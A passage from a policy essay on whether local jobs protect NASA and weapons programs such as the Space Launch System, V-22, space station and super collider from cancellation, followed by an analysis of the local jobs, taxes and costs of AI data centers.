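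The act called for the rocket to be ready by the end of 2016, but it first flew in November 2022. Such delays often put a program at risk, yet Congress gave the rocket more money than NASA had requested every year from 2012 to 2022. NASA's inspector general estimated in 2022 that each of the first four flights would cost $4.1 billion, including the capsule and ground equipment.

President Trump's budget for fiscal 2026 proposed retiring the rocket and capsule after their third flight. Congress rejected this within weeks. The tax and spending law of July 2025 included $4.1 billion to buy rockets for the fourth and fifth flights, in a NASA package that Ted Cruz of Texas, chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, had promoted. Cruz argued that the United States needed the rocket to reach the Moon before China. The package also funded the NASA centers in Texas, Alabama, Florida and Mississippi,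 and the New Orleans plant. In January 2026 Congress passed a regular NASA spending bill that rejected most of the other cuts Trump had proposed.

The rocket first carried astronauts in April 2026, when four people flew around the Moon and returned safely. By then NASA's new administrator, Jared Isaacman, had announced that the agency would drop a planned larger version with a new upper stage and fly a standard version more often. The change takes development work away from Boeing but keeps the main production lines. In early December the rocket, like most of NASA, was still funded under the stopgap law.

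The Space Launch System is the best evidence from NASA that local jobs can protect a program against a president. Two administrations proposed ending major parts of it while private companies were developing cheaper rockets, and its most active defenders came from the states with the largest stakes. But China's plan to land astronauts on the Moon by 2030 gives legislators another reason to support it, and the private rockets were not ready to replace it completely. The program has also had no fatal accidents, so Congress has not had to weigh its jobs against its safety record.

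### The vehicle and the work

After these accidents, legislators could usually protect their constituents' jobs without keeping a dangerous vehicle. The Utah booster plant is the clearest example. Its motor destroyed *Challenger*, but the plant received a larger contract to repair the design and outlasted Yellow Creek. It kept its role when the shuttle retired, not long after the *Columbia* accident, and again when Obama cancelled Constellation.

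Apollo's suppliers were less fortunate. In the late 1960s Congress could have kept them busy through Apollo Applications, but it cut the program's funding. President Nixon approved the shuttle in 1972, an election year, partly to support aerospace jobs in California, which suggests that a president's interest in local work could matter when Congress's did not. The shuttle replaced only part of the lost work. Grumman, for instance, did not get the orbiter contract, and New York lost most of its NASA work.

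Three differences probably helped the shuttle's contractors in 2010. They faced a sudden loss of work on a known date, their legislators sat on the committees writing the bill, and the new rocket's design could reuse their parts. Reusing parts made keeping the same contractors look like a way to save money as well as patronage, although the rocket was not built quickly or cheaply.

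## Weapons and research programs that survived or were cancelled

Apollo and the shuttle both flew again after accidents that killed astronauts, and both had suppliers across the country. That is weak evidence that the suppliers saved them, because cancelled programs may have had equally wide networks. Suppose nine of ten large programs that survived had suppliers in forty states, and so did nine of ten that were cancelled. Wide networks would then have made no difference to survival, but a study of only the survivors could not show this.

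Adding cancelled programs to the sample reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. Officials choose which programs to try to cancel, and a sensible defense secretary leaves alone the ones that Congress would certainly restore, so the best-protected programs may never face a serious attempt at cancellation.

### The V-22 before anyone had died in it

Dick Cheney became defense secretary in 1989 and had to cut the budget he inherited. That April he dropped the V-22, which was close to production. *V-22 Osprey Tilt-Rotor Aircraft* (Bolkcom 2004) quotes him telling the House Armed Services Committee that the aircraft would perform "a very narrow mission" that helicopters could handle.

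The prime contractors were Bell Helicopter, in Fort Worth, Texas, and Boeing's helicopter division, near Philadelphia. In May both of Pennsylvania's senators and two of its representatives lobbied Cheney at the Pentagon. UPI (1989) reported that they failed, and that an aide to one senator thought they would "have to win it in Congress".

Curt Weldon, a Republican who had a Boeing plant in his district, led the effort. In June a House subcommittee voted 11 to 7 to move $300 million from B-2 bomber research to the V-22, according to the Los Angeles Times' *House Panel OKs Cuts in Stealth Research*. Weldon said he would try to restore the bomber's money in the full committee, so he may have wanted the cut mainly as a bargaining chip. Still, the B-2's suppliers in 383 districts did not stop the subcommittee from cutting its funding.

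The V-22 also had a wide network, with subcontractors in 47 states by the count in *The V-22 Controversy* (Tracy 1992). Jim Wright, the speaker of the House, had been a powerful patron of the aircraft, which was to be built in his Fort Worth district. He resigned that summer over an ethics inquiry, but the program survived.

Congress could keep the aircraft program from being cancelled against Defense Secretary Cheney's wishes, but could not make it move forward. For three years, Cheney's office refused to spend the research money Congress provided. In December 1989 his deputy, Donald Atwood, also ordered an end to production spending (*Navy Is Told to Stop Work on Plane Congress Wants*, Los Angeles Times). In the spring of 1992 GAO advised that the Pentagon had no authority to withhold the funds, and Cheney's office released them that summer.

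Tracy describes a coalition of Congress, the contractors and the Marine Corps. Weldon's allies in the House ranged from the liberal Ron Dellums to the conservative Bob Dornan, both of California. The Marines wanted the V-22 to replace their old CH-46 helicopters. Their commandant, General Al Gray, formally supported the president's budget, but when legislators asked for his personal opinion at hearings, he told them no other replacement was acceptable. Tracy thought the program would have looked like pork-barrel spending without the Marines and probably been cancelled. Tracy may have overstated the Corps' influence, being a Marine officer who had interviewed Boeing's lobbyist and aides to the aircraft's supporters.

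On 20 July 1992 a V-22 prototype crashed at Quantico, Virginia, killing all seven people aboard. Three months later the Navy gave Bell and Boeing a $550 million contract to continue. Bolkcom points out that Bill Clinton and Al Gore were campaigning for the V-22, and that Vice President Dan Quayle announced the award. The election was 12 days away, and Texas and Pennsylvania together had 55 of the 270 electoral votes needed to win. The contractors' locations probably helped the V-22 through the presidential race as well as through Congress.

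### What the crashes changed

All 65 deaths in V-22 accidents came after Cheney first tried to end the program, and 58 came after the Navy's October 1992 contract. The coalition defending the program formed in a dispute about cost, before the aircraft had killed anyone.

In April 2000 a V-22 crashed in Arizona and killed 19 Marines. The pilot had descended too fast, and the Marine Corps blamed human factors, although the Pentagon's chief tester wanted more research on the aerodynamics. Congress was then considering a request for about $1.84 billion for the program, including 20 aircraft. The defense appropriations bill made only minor changes, mainly a $4.5 million cut, and the authorization act required voice and data recorders in every V-22.

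Another crash, in North Carolina that December, killed four Marines. Investigators traced it to a burst hydraulic line and faulty software. Around the same time, a squadron commander admitted to falsifying maintenance records.

Cancellation now looked possible. Cheney was vice president, and Weldon had just lost the chairmanship of the subcommittee that oversaw military research. The Los Angeles Times' *Cutbacks, Cancellation Possible for Osprey* reported in March 2001 that the program employed about 15,000 people in 43 states. Some legislators privately said that the deaths of 23 Marines in a year had made it harder for them to support the V-22 openly. Even Weldon expected the Marines to get fewer than the 360 aircraft they wanted.

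That April, a review panel recommended continuing the V-22 program at the lowest possible production rate while engineers fixed the aircraft. The Pentagon asked Congress to take back $475 million of that year's purchase money and add $80 million for research. Congress added the $80 million and took back $526.5 million. For fiscal 2002, it paid for nine Marine aircraft instead of 12. The V-22's supporters in Congress did not try to keep production at full speed.

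But the new rate itself protected the suppliers. The Pentagon's comptroller and the Marine commandant defended the plan to buy 12 aircraft by saying it would sustain the subcontractors during the repairs. Senator Russ Feingold, a Wisconsin Democrat and critic of the program, introduced a bill to delay it by a year while leaving enough money to maintain the production base. Representative Bob Filner, a California Democrat, proposed a one-year moratorium on purchases. Three years later, both bills were still in committee.

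The Pentagon approved full production of the V-22 in 2005. Weldon called the decision "total vindication", according to *Cheap Shots* (2005), a Military.com post. The post also cites Cheney's 1992 remark that the V-22 had become even less affordable than in 1989.

Rising cost shrank the V-22 program far more than the deaths did. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2009) found that the plan had gone from nearly 1,000 aircraft at $37.7 million each to fewer than 500 at $93.4 million each, after adjusting for inflation. The Pentagon had already reduced its plan to 458 aircraft by 1997. The final American purchase is 469, including all 360 that the Marines had wanted in 2001. The crashes delayed the V-22 by several years and forced Bell and Boeing to redesign parts of it, but they did not reduce the number that the government bought.

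Four more fatal accidents since 2022 have killed 20 people. The Congressional Research Service reports that component failures were the main cause of at least two of them. The Navy grounded the whole fleet for about three months after a November 2023 crash off Japan killed eight people, then kept the aircraft within 30 minutes of a place to land.

The authorization act for fiscal 2025 allowed $60 million more for the V-22 than the Pentagon had requested, all for safety improvements, but the program received $9.8 million less than the $535.1 million request. For fiscal 2026 the House and Senate appropriations committees both stayed within 2 percent of the request. Congress also ordered briefings and a GAO review, and a House committee complained that the Pentagon was withholding accident reports.

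Both supporters and critics of the V-22 can cite its accident record. From 2015 to 2024, the rate of the most serious accidents per 100,000 flight hours was 2.56 for Marine V-22s, slightly below the Marine average of 2.67, and 11.55 for Air Force V-22s, seven times that service's average. The Marine Corps, which has by far the most V-22s and the fewest alternatives to them, could therefore argue that the V-22 was about as safe as its other aircraft.

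Production is ending on the schedule the Pentagon had set, and the Army has already chosen Bell to build another tiltrotor, now called the MV-75. In September 2026, scores of legislators from both parties urged the administration to keep funding it (Aviation Week, *Lawmakers Call For Pentagon, OMB Support For U.S. Army's MV-75*). The next month the Pentagon restored $200 million to the program, which Bell had been spending its own money to keep on schedule (Aviation Week, *Pentagon Backfills $200 Million For MV-75 Program*).

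### The space station and the super collider

On consecutive days in June 1993, the House voted on whether to end two expensive science projects. NASA's space station was to be an orbiting laboratory with a crew of four. The Superconducting Super Collider was to be a 52-mile ring of magnets under Waxahachie, Texas, in which physicists would smash protons together to study the basic particles of matter. The House kept the station by one vote and rejected the collider by 130.

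| | Space station | Super collider |
|---|---|---|
| Cost estimate | $8 billion in 1984, $25.5 billion in 1993 | $5.9 billion in 1989, almost $11 billion in 1993 |
| Spent by 1993 | $9 billion | Over $2 billion, including Texas's share |
| House vote, 1992 | Kept, 237–181 | Rejected, 232–181 |
| House votes, June 1993 | Kept, 216–215 and 220–196 | Rejected, 280–150 |
| Senate vote, September 1993 | Kept, 59–40 | Kept, 57–42 |
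| Later House vote | Kept, 278–155, June 1994 | Rejected, 282–143, October 1993 |

Money already spent fits the different results better than cost growth does. About a third of the station's expected cost had been spent, compared with less than a fifth of the collider's. Cost growth can't explain the results, because the station's estimate had more than tripled even after a redesign made it cheaper. The station's supporters kept citing the money already spent. NASA Watch's *Rep Tim Roemers annual attempt to kill or cripple space station fails* (1996) quotes James Sensenbrenner, a Wisconsin Republican, reminding the House that taxpayers had already put in $12 billion.

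The American Institute of Physics' *Looking Back* (1993) gives jobs as part of the reason the space station survived and the Superconducting Super Collider was cancelled: the station supported far more jobs, in more places. A spokesman for the collider's laboratory thought the project was large enough to be a target but had too few jobs to protect it. A year earlier, David Obey, a Wisconsin Democrat, had called the station "a flying pork machine" because NASA had put contracts in a majority of congressional districts, the Los Angeles Times reported in *The House*.

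The collider's supporters could also point to contracts across the country. Kevles reports in *Good-bye to the SSC* that the collider had produced some 20,000 contracts with companies in most states. But most of the contract money went to five states: California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New York and Texas, with Texas getting by far the most.

Twenty-six states competed for the collider before the Energy Department chose Texas in November 1988. *Super Boondoggle* (Jeffreys 1992), a paper by an opponent of the project, quotes Congressional Quarterly's judgment that support had been "nearly unanimous" until then. Congress still voted decisively in 1989 to begin construction, but with the site settled, other states could hope only for parts of the work, and the price kept rising.

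### Counting the 1993 votes by state

*House Roll Call Vote on Cancellation of Superconducting Super Collider* (AIP, 1993) lists the members who voted for the collider on 24 June, and *House Roll Call Vote on Space Station Appropriations* (AIP, 1993) lists those who voted against the station on 28 June. Sorting the names by state gives a rough test of whether contracts influenced the votes.

| State | Members voting to keep the station | Members voting to keep the collider |
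|---|---|---|
| Texas | 29 of 30 | 28 of 30 |
| Alabama | 7 of 7 | 7 of 7 |
| Florida | 21 of 23 | 10 of 23 |
| California | 34 of 52 | 18 of 52 |
| New York | 9 of 31 | 6 of 31 |
| Illinois | 3 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Massachusetts | 2 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

Members from Texas, Alabama, Florida and California, the four states where the space station mattered most, voted for it 91 to 16. Members from the rest of the country opposed it 180 to 129, so small contracts spread across those states had not won over a majority of their members. The station survived because the delegations with large stakes voted almost as a bloc and enough other members joined them.

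The collider had one such bloc, in Texas. In the other four states that got most of its money, 27 percent of members voted to keep it, compared with about 30 percent in the 45 states that got little. At least outside Texas, members from states with more of the contracts were no more likely to support it. Alabama's unanimous support for both projects could reflect a vote trade with Texas or its delegation's liking for big technical projects.

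The count uses whole states, so a member from Buffalo counts the same as one whose district had a large contract. It also does not account for party, even though more Republicans than Democrats backed the station.

Individual members did not always support projects that brought money to their states or districts either. Charles Schumer of New York voted against the station because each of the 153 jobs it supported in his state cost taxpayers about $127,000. Anthony Beilenson, a California Democrat, also voted to end it, though his district had many station workers. Senator George Mitchell of Maine, the Democratic majority leader, opposed both the station and the collider. Silvex, a Maine metal-plating firm with 80 employees, was about to win a $65 million collider contract when Congress ended the project, according to the Portland Press Herald (1993).

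But General Dynamics's promise to build the collider's magnets at a large factory in Louisiana helped win over one of the state's senators, J. Bennett Johnston, who had opposed the project. Johnston chaired the subcommittee that handled the collider's funding and led its defense in the Senate, where the collider did almost as well as the station. Kevles adds that Johnston had also become fascinated by the physics.

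### Presidential effort, partners and the Cold War

President Clinton endorsed both projects but worked much harder for the station. The Los Angeles Times' *House OKs Space Station by 1 Vote* reported that NASA's administrator, Daniel Goldin, made more than 100 calls to wavering members in the 36 hours before the vote. Vice President Gore lobbied about two dozen members at the Capitol on the day of the vote. Because the margin was one vote, almost any of this lobbying could have decided the result.

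Five days later the station won by 24 votes. Beforehand, the White House summoned more than two dozen new Democrats to meet Gore, according to the Los Angeles Times' *House Again OKs Smaller Space Station*. But the station gained only four votes, while its opponents lost 19. AIP's *House Approves Space Station Funding; Outlook on SSC, NSF* (1993) mentions absences at the unusual Monday session as another possible reason.

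Clinton's first budget extended the collider's construction by three years, which lowered the yearly cost but raised the total. Accounts of how much the president lobbied for the collider range from moderately to not at all. Both Texas senators were attacking Clinton's economic plan at the time, so the White House had less reason to do them a favor.

Foreign partners also helped protect the station. Europe, Japan and Canada had signed an agreement in 1988 to build parts of it, so cancelling it meant breaking a promise to allies. The collider needed $1.7 billion from abroad, but the only pledge was $50 million in equipment and other in-kind contributions from India. Then the administration brought Russia into the station. AIP's *House Votes to Approve Space Station Funding by Huge Margin* (1994) credits the Russian agreement, the redesign, the cost cuts and lobbying for the 123-vote victory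 the following June. The station's contracts had not spread dramatically in a year, so they cannot explain most of the larger margin.

Kevles thinks the collider failed mainly because it lacked a national security purpose after the Cold War and because too few places had a large stake in it. Riordan, Hoddeson and Kolb, in their history of the project, emphasize its cost overruns, the lack of foreign money and the open opposition of other physicists. They believe a smaller machine at an existing laboratory would probably have survived, despite having a smaller constituency.

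The last vote was also a revolt against the appropriators. The House had voted to end the collider, but House and Senate negotiators kept its full funding in a large energy bill, and opponents were shut out of the talks. On 19 October the House sent the bill back with orders to remove the project. Two weeks earlier, it had rejected a similar attempt to save the Yellow Creek booster. The negotiators then redirected the year's $640 million to closing down the collider, which already had about 15 miles of tunnel. The space station's first section reached orbit in 1998, and crews have lived aboard since 2000.

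### Three weapons that ended anyway

The F-22 fighter is a clear case of a weapon program that was cut despite having suppliers across the country. Lockheed Martin, its prime contractor, advertised more than 1,000 suppliers in 44 states. In April 2009 Defense Secretary Robert Gates proposed ending production at 187 planes, and President Obama threatened to veto a bill that paid for more. The Air Force had long wanted at least 243, but its leaders publicly accepted the limit.

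On 21 July the Senate voted 58 to 40 to remove $1.75 billion for seven more F-22s. The six states without suppliers had 12 senators, so at least 46 of the 58 represented states with suppliers. The senators from Georgia, where Lockheed assembled the F-22, and Connecticut, where Pratt & Whitney built its engines, voted to keep the money. A crash had killed a Lockheed test pilot that March, but the debate was about cost and need. Gates was also increasing purchases of the F-35, another Lockheed fighter, which offset some of the loss for many of the same suppliers.

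The Army wanted 480 Crusaders, which were heavy self-propelled howitzers, for about $11 billion. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld cancelled the program in May 2002, after about $2 billion had been spent, because he considered the howitzer too heavy for the wars he expected. Army officials had sent Congress talking points against the decision, and the congressional delegation from Oklahoma, where the assembly plant was to be built, fought it. Congress accepted the cancellation but moved the money to other artillery work, including a lighter cannon from the same contractor, United Defense.

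Boeing's Philadelphia division was a prime contractor for both the V-22 and the Comanche, an armed scout helicopter it developed with Sikorsky, in Connecticut. In February 2004, after two decades and about $7 billion, the Army asked to end the Comanche program and spend the remaining money on other helicopters, some of which came from the same two companies. Congress agreed. Weldon still represented the Boeing plant in the House, but no service was asking for the Comanche, and the plant had other work.

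### Sponsors compared with supplier maps

The table treats the V-22 as two decisions because the circumstances in 2001 were so different from those in 1989.

| Program and date | Spread of work | Deaths before the decision | President or defense secretary | Service or agency | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-22, 1989–92 | Subcontractors in 47 states | None until July 1992, then 7 | Against until October 1992 | Marines for | Survived |
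| V-22, 2001 | Workers in 43 states | 30 | For, at a slower rate | Marines for | Survived after redesign |
| Space station, 1993 | Contracts in most districts | None | Strongly for | NASA for | Survived |
| Super collider, 1993 | Contracts in most states, most money in five | None at issue | Weakly for | Energy Department for | Cancelled |
| Crusader, 2002 | Main sites in Minnesota and Oklahoma | None | Against | Army for | Cancelled |
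| Comanche, 2004 | Main sites in Connecticut and Pennsylvania | None | Against | Army against | Cancelled |
| F-22, 2009 | Suppliers in 44 states | 1 | Against | Air Force accepted the end | Production stopped at 187 |

Whether the service or agency wanted a program correctly predicts five of the seven outcomes, all but the collider and the Crusader. The position of the president or defense secretary also predicts five, all but the collider and the V-22 in 1989. Counts of states or districts exist for five of the decisions, and all five programs had work in most of the country. Three survived and two did not, so a wide network predicts no better than guessing that every program will survive.

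Sponsors therefore look like the better guide, but the margin is tiny. Seven coin tosses would match at least five of the seven outcomes about 23 percent of the time. The cases are also famous because someone fought over them, and two of the seven concern the same aircraft. Because almost none of the programs had narrow contractor networks, the cases cannot show how many votes a wide network adds, but they do refute the claim that a wide network guarantees survival.

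A service's position also depends partly on politics. Gates dismissed the Air Force's two top leaders a year before the F-22 decision, so their successors had good reason to agree with him in public. The Marines may have held out for the V-22 partly because they knew Congress would pay for it.

In 2025 the Pentagon proposed dropping the E-7, an Air Force radar plane, but by June 2026 the White House budget office wanted to revive it, partly with money from the Navy's Hawkeye radar plane. Scanlon (2026), in *House backs $1.55 billion to revive E-7 Wedgetail, spares Navy Hawkeye*, reports that the House supported the revival but left the Hawkeye's funding alone.

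The comparison is weakest on fatal accidents, because only the V-22 had killed more than one person before officials decided its future, and the Marine Corps still wanted it after each crash. No service in these cases gave up on an aircraft because it was killing people and left Congress to choose between the crews' safety and the jobs.

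## Who gains locally from data centers and AI investment

The space and weapons programs needed money from Congress every year. AI companies pay for most of their own buildings and computers, so a legislator who wants to protect the industry mainly has to block laws that would slow it down, not defend a budget. A similar constituency could still form around AI, and data centers are a likely place for it to start because each one is in a legislator's district.

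A data center is an industrial building full of computers that store data and run internet services for users elsewhere. Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Oracle pay for most new ones, which they own or rent from landlords and investment funds. AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic use these data centers to train models and run them for customers.

*Data Centers* (Collyns 2026) puts the five companies' data center spending at about $800 billion in 2026, or 9 percent of all U.S. capital spending. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh 2026) estimates that an AI campus costs about $41 billion for each gigawatt (1,000 megawatts) of electrical power it can draw. Computers and related equipment account for two-thirds of that cost, and the buildings and power supply for the rest.

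### Jobs during construction and afterward

A large data center needs thousands of construction workers, but once it opens it employs dozens to a few hundred people. Skinner (2026), in *How many jobs do data centers create?*, notes that the permanent staff can be less than a tenth of the construction workforce, and that developers often combine the two figures in their announcements. Dougherty and Szalinski (2026), in *New data centers could create more than 120K Illinois jobs*, describe an Illinois report in which most of the 120,000 jobs would be temporary.

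Industry groups give much higher figures for permanent work. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Community and Economic Impacts of Data Centers* (2026), a 50-megawatt site supports about 740 local jobs throughout a 20-year operating life. The Chamber's *One Mid-Sized Data Center Can Generate Nearly $700 Million in Economic Output* (2026) gives a figure of 5,200 jobs for the construction phase.

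Figures like these usually come from input-output models, which start with a project's spending and estimate the jobs it creates at suppliers, then at the shops where all those workers spend their wages. *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (2026) explains that the totals can be far larger than the number of people on site. In *Data Centers and Local Job Creation*, the economist Michael Hicks objects that the models produce gross figures, because they count every data center job as new to the region although some of the staff would otherwise have worked for another local employer.

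Independent researchers avoid that problem by tracking total employment in the places where data centers opened. Corbett (2026), in *This New Study Shows If Data Centers Are Actually Creating New Jobs*, describes an MIT Center for Real Estate study of 1,584 sites that found about 2.74 additional local jobs per megawatt after three to five years. At that rate, a 50-megawatt site adds 137 jobs, less than a fifth of the Chamber's figure.

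Two other sources allow a comparison of jobs per dollar invested. *Data Centers and Local Labor Markets* (Bahar and Wright, 2026) reports that a campus costing $500 million to $2 billion typically has 50 to 200 staff. The advocacy group Food & Water Watch used an industry association's totals for Virginia of $203 billion in investment and 12,140 jobs.

| Source | What it counts | Permanent jobs per $1 billion |
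|---|---|---|
| Bahar and Wright | Staff on site | About 100 |
| Food & Water Watch | Data center employees in Virginia | About 60 |
| MIT study | All additional local jobs | About 67 |
| U.S. Chamber of Commerce | All jobs the site "supports" | About 360 |

The MIT and Chamber rows assume Van Nieuwerburgh's cost of $41 million per megawatt. Older and simpler data centers cost less, so using their costs would raise both numbers but not close the gap between them.

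The county studies give different estimates of how much data centers raise total employment. Hicks, Boyce and colleagues (2026), in *Data Centers and Local Labor Markets* (not Bahar and Wright's similarly titled paper), compared employment growth across all 254 Texas counties from 2000 to 2024 and found a short rise in construction work and almost no lasting gain. Bahar and Wright studied 93 counties that got their first large data center between 2008 and 2024, and compared each with a mix of other counties that had been growing similarly. Six years later, total private employment was 4 to 5 percent higher than in the comparison counties, or about 4,400 jobs in the median county.

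That is at least 22 times the staff of one typical campus, so the first data center is very unlikely to have produced it alone. About half of the counties later attracted more facilities, and Bahar and Wright's estimate includes the effect of those. Data center counties had also been growing faster than others before anything was built. *Data Centers And Local Labor Markets*, Bahar and Wright's adaptation for the trade magazine *Site Selection*, warns that a simple comparison would overstate the job gains threefold. According to an August editor's note on Bahar and Wright (2026) in *New evidence on data center employment effects*, they had revised earlier findings on jobs, wages and home prices.

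Location may explain some of the disagreement. Yue and Zeng (2026), in *Data centers boost jobs 4% in cities*, found that employment rose about 4.1 percent in metropolitan counties after a data center opened, and hardly at all in less populous ones. Rural counties have to bring in the electricians, equipment suppliers and technical firms that data centers hire and that cities already have.

Data centers look better on pay than on number of jobs. The Chamber puts data center wages $119,000 above the national average, but few people earn those wages. Bahar and Wright found that average weekly wages across a host county rose by about 3 percent.

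### Meta in Richland Parish

Richland Parish, in northeastern Louisiana, has 20,000 residents and is among the poorest parishes (counties) in the state. Meta announced a $10 billion data center there in December 2024. In the summer of 2026 it raised the commitment to more than $50 billion and the planned capacity to 5 gigawatts. Louisiana Economic Development's *Meta Commits More Than $50 Billion for North Louisiana Project* lists an expected 7,500 jobs at the peak of construction, about 1,000 in operation, and 1,900 indirect jobs in the region.

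That is 20 permanent jobs per $1 billion of investment. The true figure is probably lower, because 5 gigawatts would cost about $205 billion at Van Nieuwerburgh's price. The announced sum would not cover the buildings and power supply at that price, so it presumably leaves out most of the computers.

An aircraft program employs more people per dollar than a data center. In 2001 about 15,000 people worked on the V-22, and the Pentagon had requested about $1.84 billion for it that year. Each $1 billion therefore paid for roughly 8,000 years of work, or a little over 4,000 at today's prices. Meta's project would provide 133,000 years of work on the generous assumption that it employs 7,500 construction workers for ten full years, then 1,000 staff and 1,900 indirect workers for twenty. That is about 2,700 years of work per $1 billion of the announced cost, or about 650 if the full cost is $205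 billion.

But the V-22's jobs were in 43 states, and most of Meta's will be in or near one small parish. According to TechRadar, the average wage in Richland was $870 a week in late 2025, or about $45,000 a year. The jobs that count toward Meta's tax break have to pay about $93,000. Adding 1,000 of those jobs would transform the parish, but they would make up only roughly one in 380 jobs in its representative's congressional district.

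Tax revenue has reached residents sooner than the permanent jobs have. The Louisiana Radio Network (2026) reported that Richland collected $38 million in sales tax in the first quarter of 2026, six times as much as a year earlier. KPEL, a Louisiana radio station, reported that the extra revenue paid for teacher bonuses of up to $50,000. Portuondo and Brugger (2026) reported in *Pressure grows on House GOP leaders to act on data centers* that House Majority Leader Steve Scalise, a Louisiana Republican, cites the bonuses when he defends data centers.

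Much of this money will probably disappear when construction ends. Meta pays no sales tax on its servers, its cooling and electrical equipment or the building materials for the new phase. Its property tax on that phase falls by 60 percent if it creates 300 permanent jobs by 2032, and by 80 percent once it reaches 500. Meta expects to have 1,000, so it should qualify for the larger cut.

Fortune (2026) reported that the tax breaks on the original $10 billion plan were worth an estimated $3.3 billion, or $6.6 million for each of the 500 permanent jobs promised. State officials have not published the cost of the exemptions for the expansion.

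Local companies have done well so far. According to Meta's *One Year In* (2025), contracts with Louisiana firms totaled $875 million in December 2025. They had risen to more than $1.6 billion when Meta announced the expansion. Meta has also promised $1 billion for roads, water and sewers. *Turning the data center boom into long-term, local prosperity* (Goetzel, Muro and Methkupally, 2026) argues that the usual deal brings short-term construction work and little lasting benefit, but that regions can now bargain for more because companies are competing for large sites with access to power.

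### Loudoun County's tax base

Loudoun County, Virginia, west of Washington, started earlier and got a better tax deal. It has the world's best-known cluster of data centers and taxes the equipment inside them every year. Blue Ridge Leader reports a rate of $4.15 per $100 of assessed value, compared with $0.805 for homes and other real estate. At that rate, computers assessed at $1 billion bring the county $41.5 million a year, about five times as much as houses of the same value, without adding students to its schools.

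The Loudoun Coalition's *FY 2027 Budget Overview* (2026) shows data centers paying 45 percent of all local taxes and 69 percent of the year's increase. Buddy Rizer, the county's head of economic development, told the Washington Examiner that this saves the average homeowner about $3,800 a year (*How Loudoun County’s commercial tax base initiative*).

Tax revenue from data centers benefits more voters than jobs do. A plant with 200 workers matters directly to 200 households, but almost every household in Loudoun would pay more, or get less from the county, if the data centers closed. The county has more than 400,000 residents, over half a House district. Homeowners can't easily see this benefit, because the $3,800 that the county didn't charge doesn't appear on their bills, and the average homeowner's bill was still due to rise by about $141 in 2026 because of higher property values.

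The revenue is also unsteady. Loudoun County taxes the value of the equipment, so it needs companies to keep replacing old computers with expensive new ones. In one recent year the county overestimated its income because companies upgraded more slowly than expected, largely due to problems with the power grid. Data Center Dynamics reported that budget officials then considered setting aside more than $70 million to cover such shortfalls.

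### Power, water, land and tax breaks

Many of the people who pay for a data center live outside the county that taxes it. The grid that serves Loudoun covers 65 million people in 13 states. Bahar and Wright report that the grid's power supply costs rose from $2.2 billion to $14.7 billion in one year, and that data centers accounted for nearly two-thirds of the increase. Their share is about $8 billion, or $125 per person, although businesses pay part of it.

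Taxpayers hardly notice their share of a weapon program, but electricity customers see price increases on their monthly bills, and those in other states get none of Loudoun's tax revenue in return. Yue and Zeng estimate that retail power prices rise about 5 percent after a data center opens, but they could measure this only where a utility served a small enough area.

Meta has agreed to pay for all ten of the gas plants that the utility Entergy plans to build for the Richland site. Entergy expects the deal to save its other customers more than $2 billion. Its agreement with Meta lasts 20 years, but gas plants often run longer, so other customers could have to pay for them if Meta left.

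Alvarez, Argente and colleagues (2026), in *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI*, found lasting increases in employment, the number of businesses, house prices and the water drawn from public supplies. Higher house prices help owners and hurt renters. In Richland Parish, house prices reportedly rose by more than 170 percent within nine months. The parish is small and has few sales, so the figure may be exaggerated, but Goldman (2026), in *Meta’s $27 billion AI data center is causing chaos*, also describes a small town struggling with the construction. Meta's campus will cover more than 3,200 acres, and the company reportedly bought another 1,400 acres of corn and soybean fields nearby.

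States also lose revenue. At least 35 offer tax breaks designed for data centers. Virginia's sales tax exemption cost an estimated $1.6 billion in fiscal 2025. Hicks and colleagues cite a projected cost of $9 billion by 2030 for Texas's exemption, which they consider an inefficient way to create local jobs.

### Where the buildings are

Bahar and Wright used a national atlas of 1,242 data centers. The buildings are in 46 states but only 209 counties, about 7 percent of all U.S. counties. Virginia has 24 percent of the data centers, and Oregon and Texas have 7 to 8 percent each. Those three states have almost half of the 708 buildings larger than 100,000 square feet.

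If each of the 209 counties were in a different House district, data centers would be in fewer than half of the 435 districts, whereas Northrop claimed B-2 work in 383. The comparison is rough because a rural district can contain several of these counties and a big-city county can contain several districts. The large campuses now under construction will also change the distribution.

Industry groups make data center jobs look more widely spread than they are. PPC Land describes a study by the accounting firm PwC that found at least 1,000 direct data center jobs in each of 49 states in 2024. PwC defined the industry broadly and ranked California first, although Virginia has far more data centers. The Chamber offers a figure for every state, including 625 operating jobs for Alaska. Unlike Lockheed's map of F-35 suppliers, which shows existing work, these figures estimate what a new 50-megawatt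 site would support, so a senator can quote one for a state that has no such site.

A company choosing a data center site has little reason to think about votes in Congress. According to Bahar and Wright, it first looks for enough power, land and fiber-optic cable, and only then bargains over taxes. They estimate that tax breaks equal about 2 percent of construction investment for large campuses that tech companies build for themselves, and believe that most of these campuses would have been built without them.

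Companies and local officials give tax exemptions more credit for attracting investment. Rizer told SWVA Today's *Data center industry reaches critical crossroads in Virginia* that the state's exemption was a large part of the reason for more than $200 billion of investment there. Meta already liked the state-owned site in Richland when it told Louisiana officials that the project was impossible without a sales tax exemption, according to *How Louisiana made the deal for a Meta data center* (2025). Neighboring states already had such an exemption, so tax terms may well decide between otherwise equally good sites.

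Political engineering would be hard under either account, because a company that wants 5 gigawatts in one place can't divide it among 40 districts. Running models for customers may spread out more, since users get responses faster when the computers are nearby. Collyns cites an estimate that this work made up about two-thirds of AI computing in 2026, up from one-third in 2023.

### Investment beyond the buildings

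Most of the money spent on data centers leaves the country. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) estimates spending on data centers and the equipment in them at about $840 billion a year, or 2.5 percent of gross domestic product (GDP). He simulated the economy with and without the recent surge in spending, assuming that 75 percent of the extra spending went on imports. The import share was about 90 percent for computers and 10 percent for construction. In the simulation, the surge raised GDP by about 0.3 percent and lowered unemployment by about 0.1 percentage points.

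Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) reported Federal Reserve economists' estimate that AI spending added 0.73 percentage points to annual growth of 2.1 percent in the first quarter of 2026, while net imports of computers and parts subtracted 0.45. American chip plants therefore get a small part of the money, and workers in Asia get many of the jobs that an American aircraft program would have kept in the United States.

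The building trades have a larger stake. Spending on nonresidential construction other than data centers and power fell 13 percent in the year before Furman wrote, after adjusting for costs, and factory construction fell 22 percent. Electricians who finish work on a data center now have fewer factories and other projects to move to. Utilities gain from selling more power and building more plants.

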